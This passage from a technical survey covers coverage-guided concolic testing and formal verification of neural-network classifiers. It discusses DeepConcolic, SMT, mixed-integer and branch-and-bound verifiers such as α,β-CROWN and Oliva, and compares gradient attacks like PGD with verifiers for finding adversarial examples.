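The tester describes a coverage criterion as a list of requirements, each beginning "there is an input x such that" or "there are inputs x₁ and x₂ such that". The rest of the requirement may compare linear expressions in the neurons' values, combine such comparisons with "and" and "not", or count how many of them are true. Neuron coverage gives one requirement per hidden neuron, and sign-sign cover gives one per pair of neurons. Neuron boundary coverage gives two per neuron, one for an input that pushes the pre-activation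 above an upper bound and one for an input that pushes it below a lower bound.

Checking how many requirements the current tests meet is quick, but deciding whether any set of tests could meet a requirement is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every network. DeepConcolic therefore considers only one activation pattern at a time.

**Choosing a test and a requirement.** DeepConcolic runs the existing tests and picks the one closest to meeting an unmet requirement. For neuron coverage, it rescales each layer's pre-activations so that the layers are comparable, then picks the test and uncovered neuron with the highest value. For sign-sign cover, it picks the earlier-layer neuron whose pre-activation is nearest to zero. From (2, 2) on the example network, this rule picks A, whose pre-activation is −2, over B, whose pre-activation is 10. This is the right choice here because flipping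 A takes a distance of 0.4, while flipping B takes a distance of 2.

In its symbolic step, DeepConcolic solves the linear program for the chosen test and requirement if it is using L-infinity distance. L0 distance isn't linear, so DeepConcolic handles it with a global optimisation method that tries to change as few pixels as possible.

DeepConcolic adds a new input to the test set only if it lies within a given distance of some input with a known label, such as a training image. Without this validity check, a long chain of small changes could lead far away from any real image, because each accepted test can be the seed for the next. If the new input fails the check, DeepConcolic tries again until it has used up its budget for that requirement, then records the requirement as failed.

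After the search, DeepConcolic finds the labelled input nearest to each test and compares the network's predictions for the two. If they differ, the test counts as an adversarial example. This check, called the oracle, plays no part in generating the inputs, so a tester can replace it without changing the search.

### Coverage from a single image

In 2018 Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, on how much neuron coverage each achieved. Both tools started from one randomly chosen image, with a time limit of 12 hours. "Light", "occlusion" and "blackout" are kinds of image change that DeepXplore can make.

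| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L-infinity | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, light | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic reaches higher coverage in every comparison, though on CIFAR-10 its linear-programming version beats DeepXplore's best setting by less than two percentage points, and DeepXplore finished in seconds. Starting from a single image also favours DeepConcolic, because the other tools need a larger set of inputs, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. A few random test images can come close to full neuron coverage. So the comparison is decent evidence that DeepConcolic can build a covering test set from one image, but a tester with a whole dataset doesn't need that ability.

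The adversarial shares are harder to interpret. For these runs, Sun and colleagues counted adversarial examples within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 or an L0 distance of 100 pixels. They left out sign-sign cover with L0 distance because the optimisation took too long.

| Criterion | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
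| Sign-sign | 0.02% | 0.36% | not run | not run |
| Neuron boundary | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

With L-infinity distance, neuron coverage, the weakest of the three criteria, has the highest adversarial share on MNIST but a low one on CIFAR-10. Switching to L0 distance divides its MNIST share by about 26 and multiplies its CIFAR-10 share by seven. The sign-sign share of 0.02% is hundreds of times smaller than the 5.8% to 18.9% that DeepCover got for the same criterion on other MNIST networks. The two experiments used different networks, starting images and choices of neurons, and neither paper explains the gap. The adversarial share therefore depends on more than the criterion.

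Some of the adversarial examples were as close to a labelled image as possible. With neuron coverage, the smallest L-infinity distance was 0.0039, or 1/255, a single step in a pixel's brightness. The smallest L0 distance was one pixel.

DeepConcolic also searches for pairs of inputs whose outputs differ a lot relative to the distance between the inputs. For one MNIST image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic's search reached 10.38. This search doesn't use linear programming, but the result illustrates how rarely random sampling reaches the extremes of a network's behaviour.

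### Larger networks and slower searches

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) includes logs from a later version of DeepConcolic on a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The network is still modest in size, with about 155,000 parameters, but the computational requirements are already quite different.

| Search | Attempts | Tests added | Coverage before | Coverage after | Running time |
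|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, L0 | 100 | 92 | 36.49% | 56.94% | under 1 minute |
| Neuron coverage, linear program | 10 | 10 | 37.49% | 37.84% | under 15 minutes |
| Sign-sign, linear program | 10 | 3 | 0% | 0.0034% | under 15 minutes |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the linear programs covered fewer layers and the sign-sign run used a faster solver. Even so, the sign-sign programs typically had more than 100,000 constraints, compared with fewer than 4,000 for the digit networks. Seven of the ten attempts failed, and the logs don't record why. The chosen pattern could have had no solution, the solver could have run out of time, or the new input could have been too far from the data. Only four of the 105 new tests in these runs were adversarial examples, and all four came from the L0 search.

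This later version doesn't always look for the nearest input either. Before each linear program, it draws a random lower limit for the distance, by default between about 0.004 and 0.104, so that the search explores more of the region around the seed. A tester who wants the closest input has to turn this off. This version also adds an optional filter to reject inputs that look like outliers compared with the training data. Berthier and colleagues suggest it for data other than images, such as phone sensor readings, where a small distance doesn't guarantee that the values make sense together.

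### Gradients and random edits instead of a solver

DeepXplore and TensorFuzz don't use a solver. Sun and colleagues describe DeepXplore as a gradient-based search that needs several networks for the same task and includes the oracle in its objective. It therefore searches for newly activated neurons and wrong answers at the same time, whereas DeepConcolic generates inputs first and checks them for wrong answers later. TensorFuzz, by Odena and Goodfellow, is a fuzzer that looks for new behaviour inside the network and uses an approximate nearest-neighbour search to decide what is new. Sun and colleagues object that this measure has no clear maximum, so a tester can't tell what share of the possible behaviour the tests have reached. Both tools avoid the computation needed to solve constraints, but when they fail to switch a neuron, they don't rule out any activation pattern.

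### Solver-based testing in 2025

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) credits Sun and colleagues with bringing concolic testing to neural networks and describes current concolic methods as still aiming to activate individual neurons. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) applies the tool PyCT to transformers. It also uses a solver, but to find inputs that change the network's decision rather than inputs that increase coverage.

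PyCT runs the network as a Python program and replaces selected input values with objects that hold both a number and a formula. Whenever the program branches on such a value, PyCT records the condition. It stores formulas for paths not yet taken and gives them to a solver one at a time. If the solver finds a solution, PyCT runs it as the next input; if the formula has no solution, PyCT discards it. This resembles DeepConcolic's method of copying a pattern and flipping one neuron, but PyCT takes its conditions from the program's branches instead of a list of neurons.

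The 2025 method has PyCT solve the formulas in a new order, ranking the stored conditions by their influence on the network's final decision. DeepConcolic instead picks the neuron that is easiest to flip, even if flipping it hardly affects the answer. The new order is more sensible for a tester who wants a different answer, because many of the branches in a network's arithmetic have little to do with its decision. The search stops when it finds a counterexample, runs out of stored formulas or uses up its budget. Running out of budget does not show that no counterexample exists.

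Fuzzing also still uses coverage criteria. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a paper on stress-testing machine-learning systems that control electrical stimulation of the nervous system, defines neuron coverage, four of its variants, and a metric for whether a test violates a safety constraint. The safety metric is based on what the system does, so a tester can use it without knowing which neurons were on.

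## Asking for a similar input that gets a different answer

An output query is a search for an input close to the seed that gets a different answer from the network. A linear program for one activation pattern can find such an input but can't prove that none exists, so the methods below cover every pattern in the region.

### The property and its negation

A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. Let s(j, z) be the score of class j on input z, and let c be the network's answer for the seed x. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, define the usual property, local robustness, by comparing these scores. For an L-infinity radius r, the property and its negation are:

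```
property:  for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ r and every class j ≠ c,
           s(c, z) − s(j, z) > 0

negation:  there is a z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ r and a class j ≠ c with
           s(c, z) − s(j, z) ≤ 0
```

The difference s(c, z) − s(j, z) is the margin over class j. With ten classes, an input can satisfy the negation in nine ways, one for each wrong class. A tester who wants a particular error, such as classifying a 3 as an 8, keeps only the condition for that wrong class.

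In this definition, c is the class the network assigns to the seed, even if that class is wrong. If the network misclassifies the seed, a counterexample may be an input that it classifies correctly. A tester looking for adversarial examples therefore has to start from a seed that the network classifies correctly.

The example network has only one output, but we can treat f ≥ 2.7 as one answer and f < 2.7 as the other. The margin is then f − 2.7, which is 0.045 at the seed (0.749, 0.498).

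### Satisfiability solving with case splits

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a formula that mixes true-or-false choices with arithmetic and looks for values that make the formula true. In a ReLU network, the choices are whether each neuron is on or off. The solver fixes one neuron's state, checks whether the remaining constraints can still hold, then either continues or backs up and tries the other state.

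For f < 2.7 within a radius of 0.01, the search is short:

- With B off, x + 4y would have to be zero or less. It is at least 2.691 everywhere in the square, so the solver can discard both patterns with B off at once.
- With A and B on, f = 3x + y, which is at least 2.705.
- With A off and B on, f = x + 4y. A is off only where 2x ≤ 3y, and there f is at least about 2.7097.

No pattern allows f < 2.7, so the property holds.

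Zhang and colleagues cite Reluplex, from 2017, as an SMT solver dedicated to neural networks. They describe such exact methods as sound and complete but too slow for large networks. They list Marabou, another verifier, under branch and bound, though the boundary between SMT solving and branch and bound is blurred. For example, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, NeuralSAT combines approximate bounds with conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in satisfiability solving. When a combination of choices fails, the solver records it as a new constraint and never tries it again. In the example, "B is on" could be such a constraint.

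### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. This is enough to express a ReLU. Suppose a neuron has pre-activation a and output v, and a always lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. Add a switch d that must be 0 or 1:

```
v ≥ 0      v ≤ u·d
v ≥ a      v ≤ a − l·(1 − d)
```

These constraints force v = a when d = 1 and v = 0 when d = 0. For neuron A at a radius of 0.01, l = −0.046 and u = 0.054. Neuron B needs no switch because its pre-activation never falls below 2.691, so it is always on.

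A mixed-integer program also has an objective, so it can return more than a yes or a no. Minimising f over the square shows that the property holds with 0.005 to spare. The tester can also let the radius vary and minimise it subject to f ≤ 2.7. The lowest value of f in the square is 2.745 − 4r for the radii that matter here, so the smallest radius that meets this constraint is r = 0.01125. The square contains a counterexample exactly when its radius is larger than this.

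Solving the whole problem this way takes a lot of computation when many neurons need switches, so current verifiers mostly use the method for small problems or small pieces of large ones. α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which won the 2026 competition, uses it for smaller networks after computing tight bounds on the neurons.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, starts with an approximate verifier that quickly computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If not, the bound may simply be too low, so the algorithm runs the network on a candidate counterexample supplied by the verifier. If the candidate breaks the property, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm picks a neuron, splits the problem into one part where that neuron is on and one where it is off, and computes new bounds for both.

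Interval arithmetic gives the simplest bounds. At a radius of 0.01, x lies between 0.739 and 0.759, and y between 0.488 and 0.508. A's pre-activation lies between −0.046 and 0.054, so its output is at least 0. B's output is at least 2.691. Adding the two gives f ≥ 2.691, which is too low to prove f ≥ 2.7. This bound is pessimistic because B reaches its minimum only in the lower-left corner of the square, where A's output is 0.014 rather than 0.

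Splitting on A settles the question at both radii:

| | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound for the whole square | 2.691 | 2.641 |
| Lowest f with A on | 2.705 | 2.665 |
| Lowest f with A off | about 2.7097 | 2.673 |
| Result | holds | violated, for instance by (0.729, 0.478) |

The split works only if the bounds account for it. With A off, f = x + 4y, and its lowest value over the full square is still 2.691. The condition 2x ≤ 3y excludes the corner where f reaches that value and raises the minimum to about 2.7097. The β-CROWN algorithm inside α,β-CROWN includes such split conditions in its bounds and is efficient enough to run on graphics processors.

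Interval bounds alone prove the property up to a radius of 0.0082. The property still holds between 0.0082 and 0.01125, but a verifier that never splits would have to return "unknown" in that range.

**Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary.** For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(a) is at least α·a. Replacing A's output with α(2x − 3y) gives a lower bound on f of 2.691 + 0.014α at a radius of 0.01. Setting α = 0 gives the interval result of 2.691, while α = 1 gives 2.705, which proves the property without any split. The α-CROWN algorithm uses gradient ascent to adjust such slopes step by step to raise the bound.

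Checking the opposite property, f ≤ 2.8, produces a false alarm. For an upper bound, the best single line over ReLU(a) joins its values at the two ends of a's range. For A, this line is 0.54(a + 0.046). It gives an upper bound on f of about 2.813 and the candidate counterexample (0.759, 0.508), but the network outputs only 2.791 there. Splitting on A gives highest values of 2.783 with A on and 2.791 with A off, so f ≤ 2.8 holds.

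A verifier can also split the input region. If it halves the range of y, then halves again wherever the interval bound is too low, it can prove f ≥ 2.7 at a radius of 0.01 with five strips. This works for two inputs, but Zhang and colleagues note that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For images, splitting on neurons usually scales better.

If branch and bound splits on every neuron, each remaining problem is linear, and any counterexample it returns is real. The method is therefore complete, although K neurons can require solving up to 2ᴷ of these problems.

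### Looking first where a counterexample is likely

Branch and bound has to settle every piece to prove a property, but it can stop as soon as it finds a real counterexample, so a good order can save a lot of work when one exists. The classic algorithm processes the pieces in the order it created them.

Zhang and colleagues built a verifier, Oliva, that tries the most suspicious pieces first. Their ranking, which they call counterexample potentiality, gives each unsettled piece a score:

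```
score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min
```

Here depth is the number of neurons already split, K is the number of ReLU neurons, p is the bound on the margin for this piece, and p_min is the lowest such bound. The depth term is included because deeper pieces involve less approximation, so a negative bound there is less likely to be a false alarm. The bound term is included because a more negative bound suggests that the network may be further from satisfying the property.

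Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.5, but the two terms don't influence the score equally. On a network with 6,244 ReLU neurons, twenty splits add only 0.0016 to the score, so in practice the ranking is close to sorting by lowest bound first.

Oliva has two versions. The greedy version always explores the branch with the highest score. The other uses simulated annealing, a search method that makes many random choices at first and fewer later, so it sometimes explores a lower-scoring branch. This helps when the scores are misleading.

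This ordering develops an idea from Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues' *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025). Their verifier, ABONN, estimates how likely each piece is to contain a counterexample and uses Monte Carlo tree search to spend more effort on branches that have looked promising so far. They tested it on 552 problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 local robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. They chose the radii so that their own branch-and-bound baseline could not solve any problem without splitting. The table shows how many problems each tool solved, either by a proof or a counterexample.

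| Network | Problems | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 256 neurons | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 × 256 neurons | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |

Oliva's speedup of up to 80 times is relative to the baseline, which uses the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons. The median speedup was only about 2.2 times. On the MNIST networks, the medians were between 1.04 and 1.17, and on one problem the greedy version took about 50 times as long as the baseline. The highest speedups came from problems on which the baseline had run for about 1,000 seconds, so the baseline probably timed out on some problems that Oliva solved.

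The gains came on violated problems, where the greedy version had a median speedup of about 2.5 on the base CIFAR-10 network and about 3 on the deep one. On proved problems, both versions took about as long as the baseline. This is expected, since the change affects only the order of the search.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the annealing version of Oliva with ABONN on 34 violated problems. On the harder ones, ABONN often found nothing, while repeated runs of Oliva with different random choices found counterexamples. Repeated runs use more computing time, so this comparison favours Oliva somewhat. But on one problem, ABONN still found nothing when they let it run past the limit.

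### More counterexamples or more proofs

A verifier that is good at finding counterexamples may be worse at proving that there are none. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, tested several tools on 100 problems for each of five networks, of the same designs as in the Oliva study. Adding up their counts gives:

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
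|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 172 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 129 |
| BMiner, gradient version | 373 | 12 | 115 |

Oliva found six times as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved 80 fewer properties. Oliva would be the better choice here for finding new test inputs, but an engineer who needs a guarantee would choose one of the other two verifiers.

The overall ranking also differs from the one in the Oliva study. On the base CIFAR-10 network in that study, Oliva solved 154 or 159 of 173 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 58. In the 2026 test, α,β-CROWN solved 83 of 100 and Oliva solved 79. The two studies share several authors but used different sets of problems, and the choice of problems evidently matters a great deal.

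BMiner, the new verifier in the 2026 study, mainly speeds up proofs. As branch and bound splits one neuron after another, the lower bound on the margin usually rises until it is positive. Ren and colleagues call the point where this happens on each path the verdict boundary. The usual algorithm computes a bound after every split. BMiner instead splits several neurons at once, predicts where the bound will turn positive, and goes back if it has gone too far.

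This works because the bound rarely falls along a path. On four of the five networks, more than 97% of the paths had no decrease, compared with 72.3% on the larger MNIST network. The gradient version of BMiner, which predicts the boundary from how fast the bound is rising, reduced the average running time by 17% to 30% compared with α,β-CROWN. In the worst case it was 16.7% slower. Skipping ahead reduces the work needed for a proof, but it doesn't direct the search towards counterexamples.

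### When only a few pixels may change

With an L0 radius, the region is no longer a single box. For the example network and a radius of 1, it is two line segments that cross at the seed. If both inputs may range from 0 to 1, (0, 0.498) is a counterexample to f ≥ 2.7, because f is only 1.992 there.

With two inputs, a verifier can check each segment separately. But there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels in a 28 × 28 image, which is too many to check separately. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses branch and bound on sets of pixels instead of neurons. Each subproblem specifies a set of pixels and limits how many changed pixels may lie outside it. If a bound that is quick to compute can't prove the subproblem safe, the verifier splits it by shrinking the set or by fixing another pixel as one of those that may change.

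The bound takes little computation because the verifier first replaces the network's margin with a linear expression that never exceeds it. To find the worst five-pixel change to this expression, the verifier just picks the five pixels that can each lower it most, without trying every combination.

If the search has chosen all five pixels and the bound still fails to prove robustness, the verifier solves a mixed-integer program on just those pixels. Only this last step can return an adversarial example, so the method is better suited to proving robustness than to generating tests. With up to five changed pixels, it proved 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest competitor.

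### Twenty-one vowel queries

In 2020, Sena and colleagues used ESBMC to look for misclassified vowels, using the same 5 × 5 images as in their coverage experiment. For each query, ESBMC could change all 25 pixels as long as the new image stayed within a given L2 distance of the seed. This limit ranged from 0.3 to 2.5. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and a distance of 0.3 could mean changing one pixel by 0.3 or all 25 by 0.06.

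Their condition for a misclassification is stricter than a change of label. The output for the correct vowel must be below a threshold V, and at least one other output must be at or above V. Every input that satisfies this has a new highest-scoring class. But the label can also change while all the outputs stay below V, and the query would not find those inputs.

ESBMC solved 18 of the 21 cases with interval analysis and 18 without it. It timed out on two cases in both settings and solved the other 19 in at least one. All 19 produced adversarial examples, which Sena and colleagues confirmed in MATLAB, and no case ended in a proof.

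| Seed | Cases | Solved by at least one setting | Time per solved case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 77 to 127 hours |
| E | 5 | 5 | 12 to 83 hours |
| O | 4 | 4 | 4 to 16 hours |
| U | 4 | 4 | 7 to 12 hours |

Sena and colleagues report an average of about 47 hours. Interval analysis had sped up their coverage checks, but here runs with and without it took almost exactly the same time whenever both finished. It let one case finish that otherwise timed out, an O with a radius of 1.5, but made another time out, a U with a radius of 0.5.

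This is very slow for such a small network, mainly because ESBMC reproduces the program's arithmetic bit by bit. That is more faithful to the deployed program but much harder for a solver than arithmetic on real numbers. Sena and colleagues mention that Huang and colleagues' tool took between a few seconds and 20 minutes to find adversarial examples for 12-layer networks. Sena and colleagues couldn't run that tool on their own network, so this is only a rough comparison.

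The 19 successes are also less independent than they look. From their names, the cases appear to cover six pairs of a seed vowel and a wrong answer, each tested at one or more radii. If each pair uses a single seed image, any counterexample at a small radius is also a counterexample at every larger one, so six counterexamples would have settled all 19 cases. One of the timeouts was also avoidable, because ESBMC had already found a U misread as an O within a radius of 0.3, and that image is also a counterexample at 0.5. Starting such a series with the smallest radius and reusing any counterexamples found would avoid this repeated work.

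These targets were also not difficult. Sena and colleagues admit that adversarial examples are probably easy to find for a network trained on only 200 images. Three of the cases used a radius of 2.5, which is larger than the distance between their clean "A" and "O".

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition gives a good idea of what verifier developers now attempt. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools from 11 teams, up from the eight teams that Kaulen and colleagues reported for 2025. The problem set contains 3,618 queries on 553 networks, with up to six hours of running time for most groups of queries. Some of the groups are:

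| Group | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 |
| Image-generating networks | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

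These are the sizes of the problems the organisers set, and a network's place on the list doesn't mean any tool solved its queries. VGGNet16 is the largest, with 18 queries and an average of 20 minutes per query.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. If a network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, splitting the input region may solve the problem, as it did for the example network with five strips. Splitting the region usually isn't practical with thousands of inputs. The radius also matters, because a neuron needs a split only if it can be both on and off within the region. In the example, A is always on up to a radius of 0.0008, and the whole problem is linear within that radius.

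The tools also search in different ways. α,β-CROWN finished first and vibecheck second. Vibecheck combines several kinds of bounds with mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Its team built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then tries to prove the property with bounds, and returns "unknown" if both fail. It never splits a problem, but it still finished ninth, ahead of four other tools.

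A "holds" result from a competition tool isn't always a proof. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, samples and optimises inputs without using the network's internal structure, and it can report "holds" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. Anyone can still check its counterexamples by running them through the network.

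## How verifiers and gradient attacks compare at finding adversarial examples

A gradient attack and a verifier can both answer an output query by finding a similar input that changes the network's output. The attack is usually much faster, and it finds an adversarial example for most images that have one. The verifier is useful when the attack fails, because it may find an example that the attack missed or prove that there is none.

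### When a counterexample is an adversarial example

A counterexample to an output property is an adversarial example if the network classifies the seed correctly, the radius is small enough that the correct label stays the same, and the deployed network makes the same mistake when run on the counterexample.

Requiring the seed to be classified correctly can change the figures a lot. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measure adversarial error, the share of test images for which some input within the radius gets a wrong label. This share includes images that the network already gets wrong, because the region around each image includes the image itself. One of their digit networks has an adversarial error of 48.98% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, but it misclassifies 26.13% of the images unmodified. The other 22.85%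 are images that it classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within the radius.

The condition on the label is also doubtful at that radius. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the search can raise every black pixel to 0.4 and lower every white one to 0.6. A radius of 0.5 would let it turn any digit into the same grey square.

Replaying an adversarial example on the deployed network matters because arithmetic differs between machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes digit-recognition networks built to behave differently in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Gradient attacks have an advantage because they run the network at every step, so attacking the deployed version makes a separate replay unnecessary.

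### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is probably the most common gradient attack. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, give its update rule, which amounts to these steps:

1. Start at the seed or at a random point in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on the correct label.
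3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a coordinate has left the region or the legal range, move it back to the nearest edge.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 until the step limit.

A gradient attack can fail on the example network. Suppose it starts from the seed (1, −0.2), where A and B are both on and f = 2.8, and searches for an input with f above 4.05 within an L-infinity radius of 0.3. With both neurons on, f = 3x + y, so the attack raises both coordinates. In steps of 0.1 it moves to (1.1, −0.1), (1.2, 0) and (1.3, 0.1), where f = 4.0. This last point is a corner of the search square, and every further step returns the attack to it.

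But (1.3, −0.5) is also in the square, and f = 4.1 there. To reach it, the attack would have to lower y until B switches off, but lowering y near the seed makes f smaller.

Random starting points help a lot. B is off in about 42% of the square, and an attack that starts anywhere in that part ends at (1.3, −0.5). Ten random starts would all miss that part only about once in 220 tries.

A verifier doesn't depend on a starting point. Here, its linear upper bound on f is highest at (1.3, −0.5). Running the network at that point confirms the violation, so the verifier doesn't need to split.

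When PGD fails, either there is no counterexample or none of its runs started from a point that led to one. To test which adversarial examples PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues grouped digit images by their distance from the closest adversarial example. PGD with one random start nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the search radius. They suggest that a network could be made to look robust without being robust by training it so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the radius.

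### Attack first, then verify

Because attacks take so little time, many verifiers include one. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, present a verifier called Charon that combines the two methods:

1. A gradient search looks for the input with the smallest margin. If it finds a violation, Charon returns it.
2. Otherwise, Charon tries to prove the property with approximate bounds. It uses the point where the gradient search ended to help choose what kind of bound to compute.
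3. If the proof fails too, Charon splits the region in two and treats each part as a new problem.

Splitting the input region helps both the proof and the attack. If we cut the example square at y = −0.2, a gradient search from the centre of the lower half starts at (1, −0.35), where B is off, and goes straight to the counterexample. Charon guarantees only that the input it returns is within a small tolerance of a true counterexample, so a tester should replay it.

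Other tools keep running attacks during the proof search. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) finds its counterexamples by repeating a gradient attack with different settings. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs 40 steps of PGD before branch and bound. During the search, it runs more gradient attacks and also tests the inputs where its approximate bounds are lowest. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022) reports that α,β-CROWN runs PGD on solutions from its bound computation.

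When a verifier returns "violated", the counterexample may have come from the kind of attack a tester could run without the verifier, so the result is not evidence that exact solving found it.

### How many violations an attack finds without a verifier

Studies that run attacks and verifiers on the same images show how much the verifier adds. Tjeng and colleagues ran the PGD attack and their mixed-integer verifier on the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set. Four of their networks share one design, with 4,804 ReLU neurons, but were trained to be robust at different perturbation radii. For these four, the verifier determined whether each image had an adversarial example within the tested radius, taking an average of 3.5 to 7.3 seconds per image, depending on the network. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and exclude images that the network misclassifies even without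 perturbation.

| Radius | Images with an adversarial example | PGD found one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 57% |

The verifier found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, plus 976 more at the largest radius. That looks like a strong case for verifiers. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tested two of the CIFAR-10 networks from the same study with much stronger attacks. They ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts, and AutoAttack, a bundle of several attacks. These are the numbers of images for which each method found an adversarial example:

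| Network | PGD, 2017 | Mixed-integer verifier, 2017 | Attacks, 2022 | Undecided in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, radius 2/255 | 909 | 1,070 | 1,071 | 0 |
| Residual, radius 8/255 | 359 | 436 | 463 | 1 |

The newer attacks found slightly more adversarial examples than the 2017 verifier, which had a time limit of 20 minutes per image. On the convolutional network, they found one for every correctly classified image that has one. Showing this required a verifier, α,β-CROWN, which proved that all the remaining correctly classified images are robust. At least on these two networks, a more persistent attack could find most of the adversarial examples that PGD missed in 2017.

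Both of these networks had training that makes them easy to verify. On the other six networks in the 2022 study, trained on adversarial examples instead, many images remained undecided after the attacks and α,β-CROWN had finished:

| Network | Attacks succeeded | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 |
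| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 |

In total, the standard attacks found adversarial examples for 13,430 images, and 3,200 images remained undecided. A new attack then found adversarial examples for 88 of the undecided images, so the standard attacks accounted for 99.3% of the images with known adversarial examples. Their share of all images that have adversarial examples is unknown. It could be as low as 81%, if every one of the 3,200 undecided images has one.

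These attacks ran separately from the verifier and were allowed a great deal of computation. The quick attack at the start of a verifier run would presumably find fewer adversarial examples, leaving more for the verifier's own search to find.

### An attack that borrows branch and bound

The new attack, BaB-Attack, searches over activation patterns instead of pixel values, so it can switch B off in the example, which a gradient step from the seed could never do. It runs two searches at the same time.

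The top-down search is a form of branch and bound that aims to reach a fully specified activation pattern quickly. It splits on several neurons at once and uses α,β-CROWN to bound the resulting subproblems. It then randomly picks some of the subproblems that may still contain an adversarial example, favouring those with the most negative bounds, and splits them further. It passes the most promising subproblems to a mixed-integer solver, since they are much easier to solve once many neurons are fixed.

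The bottom-up search starts with near misses, which are inputs from earlier attacks that almost changed the label. It takes the activation pattern of one near miss and frees the neurons whose states differ between near misses. It then uses the mixed-integer solver to look for a better input with all the other neurons fixed. The top-down search can also use near misses, by fixing a neuron in advance if, say, 90% of them have it in the same state.

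On MNIST B, the top-down search alone found adversarial examples for 6 of the 616 undecided images. Adding the bottom-up search raised this to 31, and the full method reached 32, so most of the successes depended on information from failed attacks. On MNIST A, however, the top-down search accounted for 16 of the 20 successes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave a general mixed-integer solver the same images and one-hour limit as BaB-Attack. The solver found adversarial examples for 56 images, compared with 88 for BaB-Attack, and its successful runs took longer on all six networks. They also tried six other attacks with increased budgets, and the best, Square, succeeded on 7 images. This is good evidence that searching activation patterns finds examples that ordinary attacks miss, but the gain is small, since BaB-Attack succeeded on fewer than 3% of the undecided images. Its successful runs averaged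 from 36 seconds to almost three minutes, depending on the network.

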